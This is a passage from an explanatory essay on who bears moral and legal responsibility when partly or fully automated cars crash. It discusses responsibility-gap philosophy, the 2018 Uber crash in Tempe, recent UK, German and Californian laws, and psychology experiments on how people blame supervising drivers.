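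The company therefore meets the epistemic condition on the looser view of foresight. This alone doesn't make it blameworthy, since every carmaker can foresee that people will die in crashes involving its cars. Blame also depends on whether the risk was reasonable and whether the company could have reduced it, for example by keeping the system off motorways.

### Machines that nobody can predict

Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). When an ordinary machine causes harm, people look for a mistake by its designer or operator. But a machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither could predict or control, and Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame them for that. Society must then either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

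The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, summarises it as a process of elimination. The programmers cannot fully predict what the weapon will do, and the commanding officer's orders do not fully determine it. The weapon itself cannot suffer, so punishing it makes no sense.

Nyholm replies that unpredictability alone does not excuse anyone. If a person chooses to use a machine that she knows is dangerous and runs on a randomising algorithm, she is responsible for the harm it does because she knew she could not predict it. The same goes for a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough.

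This seems right about reckless releases, but Matthias still has a narrower case. Suppose the company tested its driverless taxi thoroughly, had good evidence that it was safer than human drivers, and could not have discovered the fault that killed the man. Using the taxi was then reasonable, so no one is culpable just for knowing that it would sometimes fail. If there is a gap in blame, it is in cases like this one. The invented Level 2 crash is different, because the driver who looked at her screen was at fault regardless of what the engineers could have predicted.

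### Humans and machines working together

Nyholm thinks the idea of a responsibility gap comes largely from imagining that automated cars act alone. He compares them to a child who robs a bank with an adult. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started the robbery, supervises it and would step in if necessary, so the adult is responsible. An automated car likewise pursues goals that a traveller has set, under rules that designers and lawmakers have chosen. Nyholm is willing to call this agency, but he regards it as part of a collaboration that humans direct.

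To decide which human bears most of the responsibility, Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the car, who can stop it, whose preferences about driving style it follows, who is best placed to observe it on the road, and who understands in broad terms how it works. He adds that ownership and professional roles matter.

In the invented crash, the answer to some of these questions is the driver, and to others the company. The driver was supervising, could have stopped the car and had the best view of the road. The company chose how the car drives and understood the system better. Nyholm admits that such cases are hard, because an owner and a manufacturer do not obviously have a shared project, and he does not try to settle them.

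Nyholm's analogy also assumes that the supervisor is supervising. The adult in the bank intends the robbery and is paying attention to it. Nobody intended the man's death, and the research on attention gives reason to doubt that a driver can watch a machine as well as the adult watches the child. The driver whose mind wandered had the job of supervising, but she may not have been able to do it. Nyholm shows that people are involved in nearly every crash of an automated car, but their involvement does not prove that one of them is to blame.

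### Sharing responsibility among users

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) doubt that users of fully autonomous cars that drive at least as safely as the average person could usefully watch for danger. Germany averaged one injury crash per 1.46 million kilometres driven from 2005 to 2009. At that rate, someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would be in one about every 97 years, and less often in a safer car.

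They accept that users have a duty to watch as long as watching prevents crashes. But they argue that if people typically cannot intervene in time, the state commits a kind of defamation when it blames a user for a death. By convicting her, the state tells the public that she did wrong, and she has a moral right that it not say this falsely. This is a strong argument for excusing a driver whose mind wandered, if careful supervisors turn out to lapse as she did, but not for excusing one who chose to look at her screen.

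Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin instead propose that users share responsibility for the risk they impose together. Anyone who uses a car exposes others to danger, even if she does nothing blameworthy. Whether her car kills someone is a matter of luck, so it would be unfair to make her bear the cost alone. They suggest a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based partly on distance travelled.

Nyholm takes up the philosopher John Danaher's worry that a tax will not satisfy people who want to see someone punished. Danaher calls the result a *retribution gap*. But wanting to punish someone is not a good reason to do it when nobody is at fault.

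A more serious weakness of the proposal is that users cannot repair the software. If they pay for every crash, the company has less reason to make its cars safer. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin recognise this danger when they discuss manufacturers, and suggest that partial liability might encourage safety without making the technology too expensive to develop. Their scheme therefore works best alongside some liability for the company. Even a well-funded insurance scheme would only give the man's sister money collected from thousands of strangers, without explaining why he died.

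### Four gaps, or none

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people who disagree about whether a responsibility gap exists often mean different kinds of responsibility. They distinguish four gaps, each of which could arise in the invented crash.

- A *culpability gap* arises if nobody deserves blame, for example because the driver's lapse was excusable and the engineers could not have foreseen the fault.
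- A *moral accountability gap* arises if the people involved cannot explain their part in what happened, perhaps because the software is too opaque.
- A *public accountability gap* arises if officials cannot explain to citizens why they allowed the system, perhaps because the company keeps its test results secret.
- An *active responsibility gap* arises before any crash, if people do not realise that preventing one is their job or lack the ability or motivation to do it.

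Distinguishing the gaps is useful because closing one may leave the others open. Compensation from an insurer closes none of them, though it may meet the family's most urgent need. A complete technical explanation may show that nobody was to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "solutionism" for expecting a legal or technical fix to be enough on its own.

It's odd to call their fourth gap a lack of responsibility, however, because an engineer who ignores a danger she should have dealt with is responsible for ignoring it. The gap is a lack of responsible conduct. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues more broadly that the current concept of a gap is defective, and proposes replacing it with two more precise ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

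Other philosophers doubt that there is a gap. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* lists several of them, including Daniel Tigard, who argues that there is no gap once the concepts are clear, and Christian List, who thinks AI systems might themselves bear responsibility, as organisations can. Peter Königs asks why a gap would be a problem if it did exist.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller take this sceptical position. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and people accept that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller think the same can be true of intelligent machines, provided that the machines reduce the overall risk, the risk to each person is as small as possible, and the tolerance for failure is as low as is technologically feasible.

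Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable. But they object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas people disagree about what it means for automated cars. They also worry that the phrase "technologically feasible" leaves the decision to experts, who may sincerely believe they did enough when the public would have expected more. For a similar reason, courts have become less willing to let doctors alone define medical negligence. Their objection supports public standards for automated cars more than finding someone to blame after every crash.

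In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher goes further and suggests that a responsibility gap may sometimes be welcome, because leaving a tragic choice to a machine can spare people the moral burden of making it. This argument hardly applies to the invented crash, in which braking would have harmed nobody.

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the disagreement to an older one about how much reactive attitudes such as resentment should matter in a theory of responsibility. That would explain why more facts about cars don't settle it. People who think resentment is central to responsibility will be troubled when nobody is a fitting target for it, while those who mainly want safer roads and compensated victims may not see a problem.

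### Answering without being at fault

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that crashes of automated vehicles leave too many people responsible, not too few. By responsibility he means answerability, and he proposes a sufficient condition for it. A person has to answer for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she was not at fault.

Kiener's main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child despite driving with all due care. Blaming the driver would be unfair, but he would treat the parents with contempt if he told them that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the parents are entitled to an answer, which may be as short as saying that he did his best and could not prevent it. Shoemaker disagrees. He thinks people should have to answer only for what reflects their judgement, and the child's death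 does not reflect the driver's.

Kiener's view fits the driver whose mind wandered. She played a part in the man's death and it was her job to prevent such a death, so she owes his family an answer even if her lapse was excusable. The people who built and tested the system may owe one too. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road and speeds the car up, while Dan fits tyres with poor grip in the wet. The car skids and crashes, though neither choice alone would have caused that. Kiener holds that both must answer for the crash and that neither can use the other's contribution as an excuse.

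The invented crash has the same structure, because either an attentive driver or a working detector would have saved the man. The driver and the engineers each have to answer for his whole death, though one may have more to answer for than the other. What they each have to answer for doesn't need to add up to 100%, unlike the shares a jury assigns when it divides compensation, as in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

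Kiener accepts that this abundance is hard to deal with in practice. If fifty people owe the family an answer, each can wait for someone else to go first, and the family may receive fifty accounts that explain very little. Strict answerability also leaves the culpability gap open, because people who are not at fault do not become blameworthy by answering. It is best seen as an account of what people owe one another after a death, whether or not anyone deserves blame.

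A related proposal is that people should take responsibility voluntarily. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* borrows Danaher's word *responsibilisation* for this and applies it to doctors who rely on systems they cannot fully understand. A car company could do the same by promising to answer for every crash while its system is driving. That would be admirable, but companies with something to hide are the least likely to volunteer. This is one reason for the law to decide in advance who has to answer.

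### Meaningful human control

Some philosophers would rather design systems so that gaps are less likely to arise. *Meaningful human control* began as a demand, in debates about autonomous weapons, that humans keep control of decisions to use lethal force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed this demand into a theory that sets two necessary conditions for such control.

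Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person controls an action in the sense relevant to responsibility if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is her own. Someone with a severe phobia may see a good reason to go outside but be unable to act on it, so her process is not responsive enough. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and adapt both requirements to it.

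The *tracking* condition requires the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, across a range of possible circumstances. One illustration is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It classified the photographs it was given correctly, but it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

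To apply this to the invented crash, we ask what the car and its driver would do in slightly different situations. If the car brakes for slowing traffic but not for stationary vehicles, it may be responding to movement, although the reason to brake is that something is in the way. The driver could make up for this, because tracking concerns the car and driver together. The combined system brakes for the stalled car when she is watching the road, but not when she is looking at the screen. So whether the system satisfies the condition overall depends on how reliably ordinary drivers watch the road.

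The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold her to account for it. This differs from tracing a driver's blame back to an earlier choice, because the condition concerns whether such a person exists before anything goes wrong.

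Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how a weapon could fail this test. The programmers know its limits but assume commanders are responsible for using it properly, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Partial automation can fail in the same way when the people who know the car's limits are not the people who accept responsibility. The engineers know that the car misses stationary vehicles but regard watching for them as the driver's job. The driver accepts that job but believes the car will brake.

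The condition can seem too easy to satisfy, however. A driver who could have read about the system's limits in the manual was arguably "in a position to understand" them, so tracing succeeds even if nobody actually understood them. The theory is more useful if it requires that ordinary users can realistically be expected to understand these limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven support this stricter reading when they say that designers must find out whether drivers are able and motivated to do their part, and must enable users to check whether a system will let them do their duty.

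Their theory does not require someone to have a hand on the controls at all times. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* notes that an operator may have too little time and information to control anything. Conversely, a driverless shuttle in a separate lane could be under meaningful control even if it could not cope with pedestrians, because it would never meet them. In an earlier white paper, *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*, Santoni de Sio (2016) thought that, given the technology of the time, control would be easier to preserve with partial or supervised automation than with full automation. Later evidence about how drivers behave at Level 2 makes that less obvious.

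Calderonio objects that insisting on control may sacrifice the benefits of automation. This is a fair objection if control means constant human supervision, but tracking and tracing do not require that. A greater limitation is that the theory does not specify which reasons are relevant or how much reliability is enough, so people who disagree about acceptable risk will disagree about whether a car meets the standard. Meaningful control also does not guarantee good conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have it fully under control.

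If a system fails the conditions, someone may still be responsible for the harm it does. Whoever released it may be to blame for doing so, provided they could have known that nobody properly controlled it.

### The crash in Tempe

A supervising driver, engineers, a company and a regulator all had a part in the first pedestrian death caused by an automated test car. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing, in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was alone in the car, and her job was to monitor the system and take over if necessary. The details below of what the car registered and what Uber had decided come from the NTSB's 2019 report.

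The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). It classified her first as a vehicle, then switched between vehicle, bicycle and "other". It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

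With 1.2 seconds left, the system detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second then, to reduce emergency braking for false alarms and give the operator time to act. After that second, it was too late to avoid the collision. The software was designed not to brake at full strength merely to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

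At 44 mph (71 km/h), a car covers about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and the same firm braking as in the invented crash, it could stop in about 57 metres. Even with 1.2 seconds left, immediate full braking would have cut the impact speed to roughly 25 km/h. The differences between these outcomes and the actual crash came from decisions that people at Uber had made months earlier. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering.

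Vasquez was looking down towards the centre console for most of the last few seconds and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Records showed that the phone was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had been looking at a work device. Which account is true affects how much blame she deserves, but on either account she was not watching the road.

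Uber had decided in 2017 to put one operator in each car instead of two. It recorded the operators on camera but seldom checked the recordings, and it had no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

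Only one of these parties faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging Uber as a corporation. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms.

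Vasquez deserved some blame. She could have stopped the car, and unlike a private motorist, she was trained and paid to watch. But Uber could foresee that a lone operator would become complacent and look away, it had the means to check for this, and it had chosen software that relied on her at the last moment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, writing before the case ended, thought the legal process used too narrow an idea of control. Others have called Vasquez a *moral crumple zone*, a person who takes the blame for a system they only partly control.

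The case is poor evidence of a culpability gap, since several people had made avoidable mistakes, but it is better evidence of an accountability gap. The NTSB did get Uber to explain its decisions and prompted it to change some of them. But no executive had to defend in court the decision to remove the second operator, and the confidential settlement gave the public no explanation.

### Laws that name someone in advance

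Some recent laws try to settle who has to answer before anyone crashes.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has the most detailed rules on who must answer for a self-driving car. Before the government authorises a car as self-driving, it must be satisfied that the car can drive safely and legally without human monitoring. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers". Each authorised car must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives. Regulators can fine this company, order it to put things right, or suspend the car's authorisation.

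The person in the driver's seat becomes the *user in charge*. While the system is driving, she is immune from prosecution for offences arising from how the car is driven, such as speeding or dangerous driving. She still has other duties, such as insuring the car. If the car asks her to take over, she loses the immunity when the time allowed for the handover runs out. Journeys with no user in charge need a licensed operator.

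The Act would not help the invented driver, because her car is at Level 2 and requires her supervision, so she remains the driver in law. It would affect the company's advertising, though, since it makes it an offence to market a car that has no authorisation in ways likely to confuse people into thinking it can drive itself. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots of driverless services from spring 2026.

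Germany has allowed driverless vehicles (Level 4) in approved areas since July 2021, when it amended its Road Traffic Act. The law requires a human *technical supervisor*, who must be able to switch the vehicle off from outside and approve a manoeuvre when the vehicle cannot proceed on its own. She does not have to watch it continuously, and her main duties begin when it signals that intervention is needed.

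So the German law guarantees that there is a supervisor, but the supervisor is not to blame for every crash. If an empty taxi failed to detect the man behind the stalled car, it would send the supervisor no signal, and the supervisor would have done nothing wrong. Under the ordinary German rule, the vehicle's keeper would still be liable for damages regardless of fault, and compulsory insurance would cover them.

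A simpler problem arose in California in September 2025, when police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn and found nobody inside. A ticket for a moving offence had to go to a driver, so the officers could not write one and contacted the company instead.

The state legislature had already passed a remedy in 2024, but it took effect only on 1 July 2026. Police can now send a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* to the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company has to pass the notice on to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls its permit. Unlike a human driver's ticket, the notice carries no set fine, so its effect depends on whether the department acts on repeated violations. The same law requires driverless cars to have a two-way voice link so that emergency crews can speak to someone who can help.

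### Whether the law restores the conditions or replaces them

These rules do some of each. The British immunity makes legal judgements more accurate, because a user who may lawfully stop watching the road neither controls the car nor knows what is in front of it. Convicting her of careless driving would be the kind of false public accusation that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin object to.

Naming a company beforehand changes the moral situation as well as the legal one. The company takes on an obligation to prevent harm, and it knows that others will hold it to account, knowledge that is half of the tracing condition. By Kiener's argument, the obligation entitles victims to an answer from the company even if it did nothing wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that legal roles help to determine who is in control, but they warn that assigning someone a duty is not enough if she does not understand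 the system or feel that its actions are her own. A technical supervisor who cannot tell why a taxi has stopped would meet the German requirement for a human being without providing much human control.

Compensation without fault is more plainly a substitute. In Germany the keeper pays whether or not he could have prevented the crash, and in Britain an insurer generally pays the victims when an authorised car causes a crash while driving itself. This is a good way to help an injured person quickly, and she does not have to prove a fault in software she has never seen. But it does not settle whether anyone deserves blame, and no statute can change whether a keeper, an insurer or a remote supervisor knew about the man on the motorway.

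Another provision of the British Act comes closer to the moral conditions. A company commits an offence if it gives the authorities false safety information or withholds information it should have disclosed, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Suppose a company knew that its cars missed one stalled vehicle in 2,000 and concealed this to get them authorised. It would have known about the danger and chosen to hide it while there was still time to prevent a crash, even though it would not have known which stalled vehicle its cars would miss.

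## Common errors in blaming drivers of automated cars

Laws can specify in advance that a company is responsible, but jurors, journalists and victims' families also judge drivers, often knowing only an outline of what happened. When psychologists give people short descriptions of crashes in which a human was supposed to be supervising the car, people usually blame that human more than the car or its maker. The experiments support the criticism that people seem to overlook how far supervising a machine causes the lapses they blame drivers for. This is narrower than the view of some researchers that blaming the human more is unreasonable.

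### Blame for a driver who could no longer cope

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment closest to the invented crash. The researchers gave each of 250 licensed drivers one of five versions of a story. In it, a driver called Robyn is supervising a car that has driven itself without trouble for a long time. The car meets a situation it does not recognise and asks Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn fails to, and the car crashes.

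In one version Robyn was paying full attention. In two others Robyn was looking for a podcast or wondering what to have for dinner, which Beckers and colleagues intended as short distractions, lasting seconds. In the last two Robyn was reading news articles on the car's screen or daydreaming about a holiday, which they intended as long distractions, lasting minutes. Participants rated on 100-point scales how aware Robyn would be of the situation, whether Robyn could take control successfully, and how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer each were. Twelve participants failed the attention checks, which left 238.

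Participants recognized that distraction impairs a driver. They rated the distracted drivers about 46 points less aware than the attentive one and about 35 points less able to avoid the crash. (Both figures are calculated from the paper's coefficients, which is −30.9 for awareness, because its coding puts the two groups one and a half units apart.) But participants who rated the driver less able did not hold the driver significantly less responsible. With awareness and ability held constant, they assigned the distracted drivers about 15 points more responsibility than the attentive one. They assigned the car about 65 points less responsibility than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. Neither received significantly more when the driver was less able.

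Perceived ability may affect how much responsibility people assign to a driver, even though the effect was not statistically significant. The best estimate is that participants assign 0.7 points less responsibility to a driver who seems 10 points less able, and the upper limit of the 99% confidence interval is 2.3 points. At that limit, a 35-point loss of ability would reduce responsibility by about 8 points. Beckers and colleagues think that responsibility should not exceed ability, but their participants were clearly not following that rule.

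Participants also held drivers whose minds had wandered about as responsible as those who had chosen to do something else. This finding is less secure because fewer than 50 people on average read each version, and ratings for the driver were already high, leaving little room for a deliberate distraction to raise them.

The paper's text treats the distraction in the holiday version as lasting minutes, but its table quotes the version as saying that the driver was not paying attention "for a few seconds". If participants read those words, the long daydream was no longer than the short one, and the study did not test daydreams lasting minutes.

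### When the human and the machine both fail

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied how people divide blame between two drivers of the same car. The main driver controls the car, while the other monitors and can override. Either can be a human or a machine. In some scenarios, the monitor wrongly swerves into a pedestrian. In others, the main driver heads towards a pedestrian and the monitor does nothing.

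When only one of the two drivers made a mistake, participants blamed that one about 60 points more, with no reliable difference between humans and machines. When both made a mistake, they blamed the human more. Having a human partner seemed to reduce the blame a machine received. Participants assigned 57 points of blame to a machine that drove into someone while a human was monitoring it, but 68 when a second machine was, although the first machine did the same thing in both cases.

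The size of the gap varied widely. People blamed the human about 17 points more in the first two studies and 11 points more in a later one that used realistic newspaper articles. In a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap was only 2.6 points, which is still statistically reliable but unlikely to decide a trial.

Awad and Levine expect juries to be too lenient towards carmakers, and suggest that federal safety standards may be needed. They point out that before the 1960s American carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to a car's occupants, because people blamed drivers. They add that carmakers improved their designs only when the law required crashworthy cars. *Benavides v. Tesla* fits their prediction only in part. The jury put two thirds of the responsibility on the driver, but also awarded heavy punitive damages against Tesla.

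Other experiments seem to show the opposite bias. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people consider how difficult a situation was, but blame automated vehicles more than human drivers regardless of difficulty. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues) reports the same tendency among 2,647 participants when the story left out the details of the accident.

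These results are compatible with Awad and Levine's because the comparisons differ. These studies compare a machine in one crash with a human in another, whereas Awad and Levine compare a machine and a human involved in the same crash. People may demand more of a machine that drives alone, yet still blame the human when there is one. The human's role as supervisor may matter too. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, studied humans and machines that acted independently. In two of their three studies, breaking a norm increased blame about as much for a machine as for a human.

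### Cars that need no supervisor

When a car drives itself completely, most of the blame moves to its maker. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the same research, reports average blame ratings for a car that fails to swerve away from a pedestrian. If a human was supposed to be monitoring the car, the human scored 70 and the industry (the car or the company) scored 60. If the car was fully automated, the human scored 33 and the industry 76.

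A score of 33 is still high for someone who had nothing to do. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) ran seven experiments with 2,668 people, comparing the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. All three vehicles injured a pedestrian in the same way. Participants held the two users of driverless cars more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger. They expected these users to have foreseen the possible consequences of using such a car, but did not think the users had more control over the driving.

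This judgement is hard to defend in the case of the taxi passengers. Anyone who gets into a taxi can foresee that it might hit somebody. Choosing a driverless one makes a passenger more responsible only if she had reason to think it more dangerous, and she may have had good reason to think it safer.

### Whether people are making a mistake

The rule that responsibility should not exceed ability cannot be right in general, because it would excuse a driver who is too drunk to avoid a pedestrian. If participants blamed the driver for the crash because the driver had decided to look away, they had no reason to reduce the blame when that decision left the driver unable to prevent the crash.

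Many participants reasoned that the driver, Robyn, had chosen to buy or use a partly automated car, or that the manual explains what the driver has to do. Someone who blames Robyn for taking on the job of supervisor and then neglecting it can consistently believe that Robyn could do nothing by the time the car asked for help. The question was also broad. Beckers and colleagues asked to what extent each actor was "responsible for the accident", and meant this to cover legal, causal and role responsibility as well as moral responsibility. A high rating might mean only that watching the road was Robyn's job.

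Participants may instead have blamed Robyn for not using a capacity, as capacity theorists would. This fits the version in which Robyn was attentive. The published coefficients imply that people rated this driver at about 75 for ability and a little over 70 for responsibility, so they apparently thought Robyn could and should have coped.

It is hard to justify blaming a driver whose mind wanders as much as one who deliberately reads the news. Both accepted the role of supervisor, but the one who reads the news also chose to neglect it. On capacity theories of responsibility, the daydreamer is blameworthy only if she could have kept her mind on the road, and research on vigilance makes that doubtful after a long, uneventful drive. If people do blame the two equally, some of them are probably mistaken about what supervisors can do.

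Two details of the study support this diagnosis. Only a few participants mentioned human limitations such as slow reactions, and they held the driver less responsible than the others did. Most participants also had little experience driving partly automated cars. Of the 250, 137 had never driven one and 64 did so rarely.

*Human and machine drivers* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2023) found that people hold the human less responsible as automation increases, partly because they think the human has less control. People therefore consider control when a car's design visibly removes it, but they may not notice when automation reduces a driver's control less visibly, by dulling her attention.

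### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test these explanations by starting with a story about a supervisor whose mind wanders and changing one thing at a time.

| Change to the story | What a fall in blame would suggest |
|---|---|
| A rental clerk wrongly tells the driver that the car needs no supervision | People were blaming her for neglecting a role she had accepted |
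| The obstacle appears so late that even an alert driver would hit it | People were blaming her for a capacity she failed to use |
| Participants first read that most careful drivers' minds wander after an hour of supervising | People had not realised how hard the job is |

If none of these changes made a difference, participants would seem to be blaming whoever sits at the wheel, and it would be much more reasonable to call this a bias. A version set in an ordinary car would show whether they blame the driver any less when the car is automated. Participants should also say separately whether the driver caused the crash, whether it was her job to prevent it, and how much blame she deserves.

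The experiment would have to be much larger than the one by Beckers and colleagues. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a plausible guess, researchers would need about 400 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can similarly protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, even though she had only limited control.

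Elish's evidence is several high-profile accidents and the media coverage of them. The Observer lists the people in this position as the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane, and the safety driver in Uber's test car. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open while a control-room light led the operators to think it was shut. In the Air France crash of 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly the plane by hand, and they stalled it. In both cases the operators made serious errors, but the machine had given them misleading information or handed them control at a very difficult moment.

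Famous accidents can show how the nearest human comes to be blamed, but not how often this happens. Awad and Levine's experiments give some independent support, because people blamed the machine less when a human shared the driving. But the gap was small in their representative sample, which suggests that the public's first reaction explains only part of the pattern. Prosecutors and companies may matter more, because prosecutors decide whom to charge and companies can publish their own account of a crash within days.

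Some supervisors are at fault, however. Uber's operator was not watching the road, and the driver in *Benavides* had repeatedly ignored warnings to pay attention. Calling an operator a moral crumple zone implies that people have blamed her wrongly, or at least too much, so the term is not a defence in itself. Before we apply it, we have to establish how much control she had and how well she used it.

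Even deserved blame can protect a company if it stops people from asking further questions. A useful test is to ask whether anyone would have looked harder at the software if the supervisor had been alert but had run out of time. If so, her fault has diverted attention from the company's part in the crash, which was the same either way.

### Hindsight and outcome bias

People who know how something ended tend to think the ending was predictable. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this *hindsight bias* in 1975 with accounts of little-known historical events. Participants who were told the outcome rated it as more likely than other participants did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

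After a fatal crash, people tend to overestimate how likely a four-second look at a screen was to kill someone. Suppose that something the car cannot handle comes into view 150 metres ahead once in every 1,000 hours of driving. Given the stopping distance worked out earlier, the driver can look away for about 1.9 seconds after it appears and still stop in time. A four-second glance therefore leads to a collision only if the obstacle appears during the first 2.1 seconds. Since 1,000 hours is 3.6 million seconds, the chance of this is about one in 1.7 million.

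Such a glance is still careless, given what is at stake. If drivers took ten million such glances a day, about six would end in a collision. But a juror who thinks the driver ignored an obvious and immediate danger misunderstands what she did.

Hindsight also distorts judgements of companies. After a crash, an engineer's email warning about stationary vehicles may look damning, even if it was one of hundreds of warnings and most of the others described problems that never caused harm. Investigators should read the other warnings before deciding that managers ignored an obvious one.

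*Outcome bias* means judging a decision by its result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found in 1988 that people thought worse of a surgeon's decision to operate if the patient died than if he lived, although the operation's risk was the same. A driver who looks at her screen for four seconds on an empty motorway makes the same decision as the driver in the invented crash, but most people would barely criticise her.

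The driver who killed the man still has something to answer for that the other driver does not, and philosophers who write about *moral luck* disagree about whether she is also more to blame. But the death cannot make her driving beforehand any more careless. Every story used by Beckers and colleagues and by Awad and Levine ends in a crash, so we cannot tell from these studies how much of the blame came from the outcome. Adding a version in which the pedestrian steps out of the way in time would help to measure this.

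### Excusing everyone

People who know the research on automation can make the opposite mistake. They may attribute the driver's lapse to monotony and the engineers' decisions to deadlines, and conclude that the system is at fault rather than anyone in it.

Nearly every wrong has an explanation, but an explanation excuses a person only if it shows that she could not reasonably have been expected to act differently. A driver's temptation to change the music does not meet that standard. Neither does commercial pressure on a manager who knew that the car failed to detect stationary vehicles and could have kept it off motorways at little cost. Much of what people call the system consists of decisions like this manager's, so people who blame the system should ask who made those decisions.

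Excusing drivers too readily could also make them less careful. Awad and Levine worry that if people blame the machine, drivers may learn not to correct its mistakes. This is speculative, but drivers who expect to be excused have one less reason to watch the road.

### A checklist for judging the crash

These questions could help a judge, juror or investigator avoid the main errors. The answers are about the driver who looked at her screen and, where it matters, the driver whose mind wandered.

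1. *What could she see at each moment?* Write this down before discussing the death. The road looked clear when the first driver reached for the screen, and the stalled car came into view just as she looked down.
2. *How would you judge her conduct if nobody had been hurt?* Taking her eyes off the road for four seconds at 100 km/h was careless even if the lane had been empty, though less shocking than it seems once we know that a man died.
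3. *Did she choose the lapse?* The first driver chose to use the screen. The second driver did not choose to think about work, so what matters is whether she knew that her attention was likely to drift and what she did about it.
4. *How would careful people have done in the same job?* Compare her with others who have supervised such a car for as long, rather than with an ideal driver. Almost anyone could have left the music alone. How many would have kept their minds on the road is a question for an expert witness.
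5. *What did she believe about the car, and who gave her that belief?* Ask what the manual, the advertisements and her own experience had taught her about stationary vehicles.
6. *Would you ask the company the same questions if she had been alert?* Find out what it knew about missed vehicles and what a remedy would have cost.
7. *Which judgement are you making?* Whether she caused the death, whether it was her job to prevent it, how much blame she deserves and who should pay are separate questions. A juror who has agreed that watching the road was her job has not yet decided how much she is to blame.
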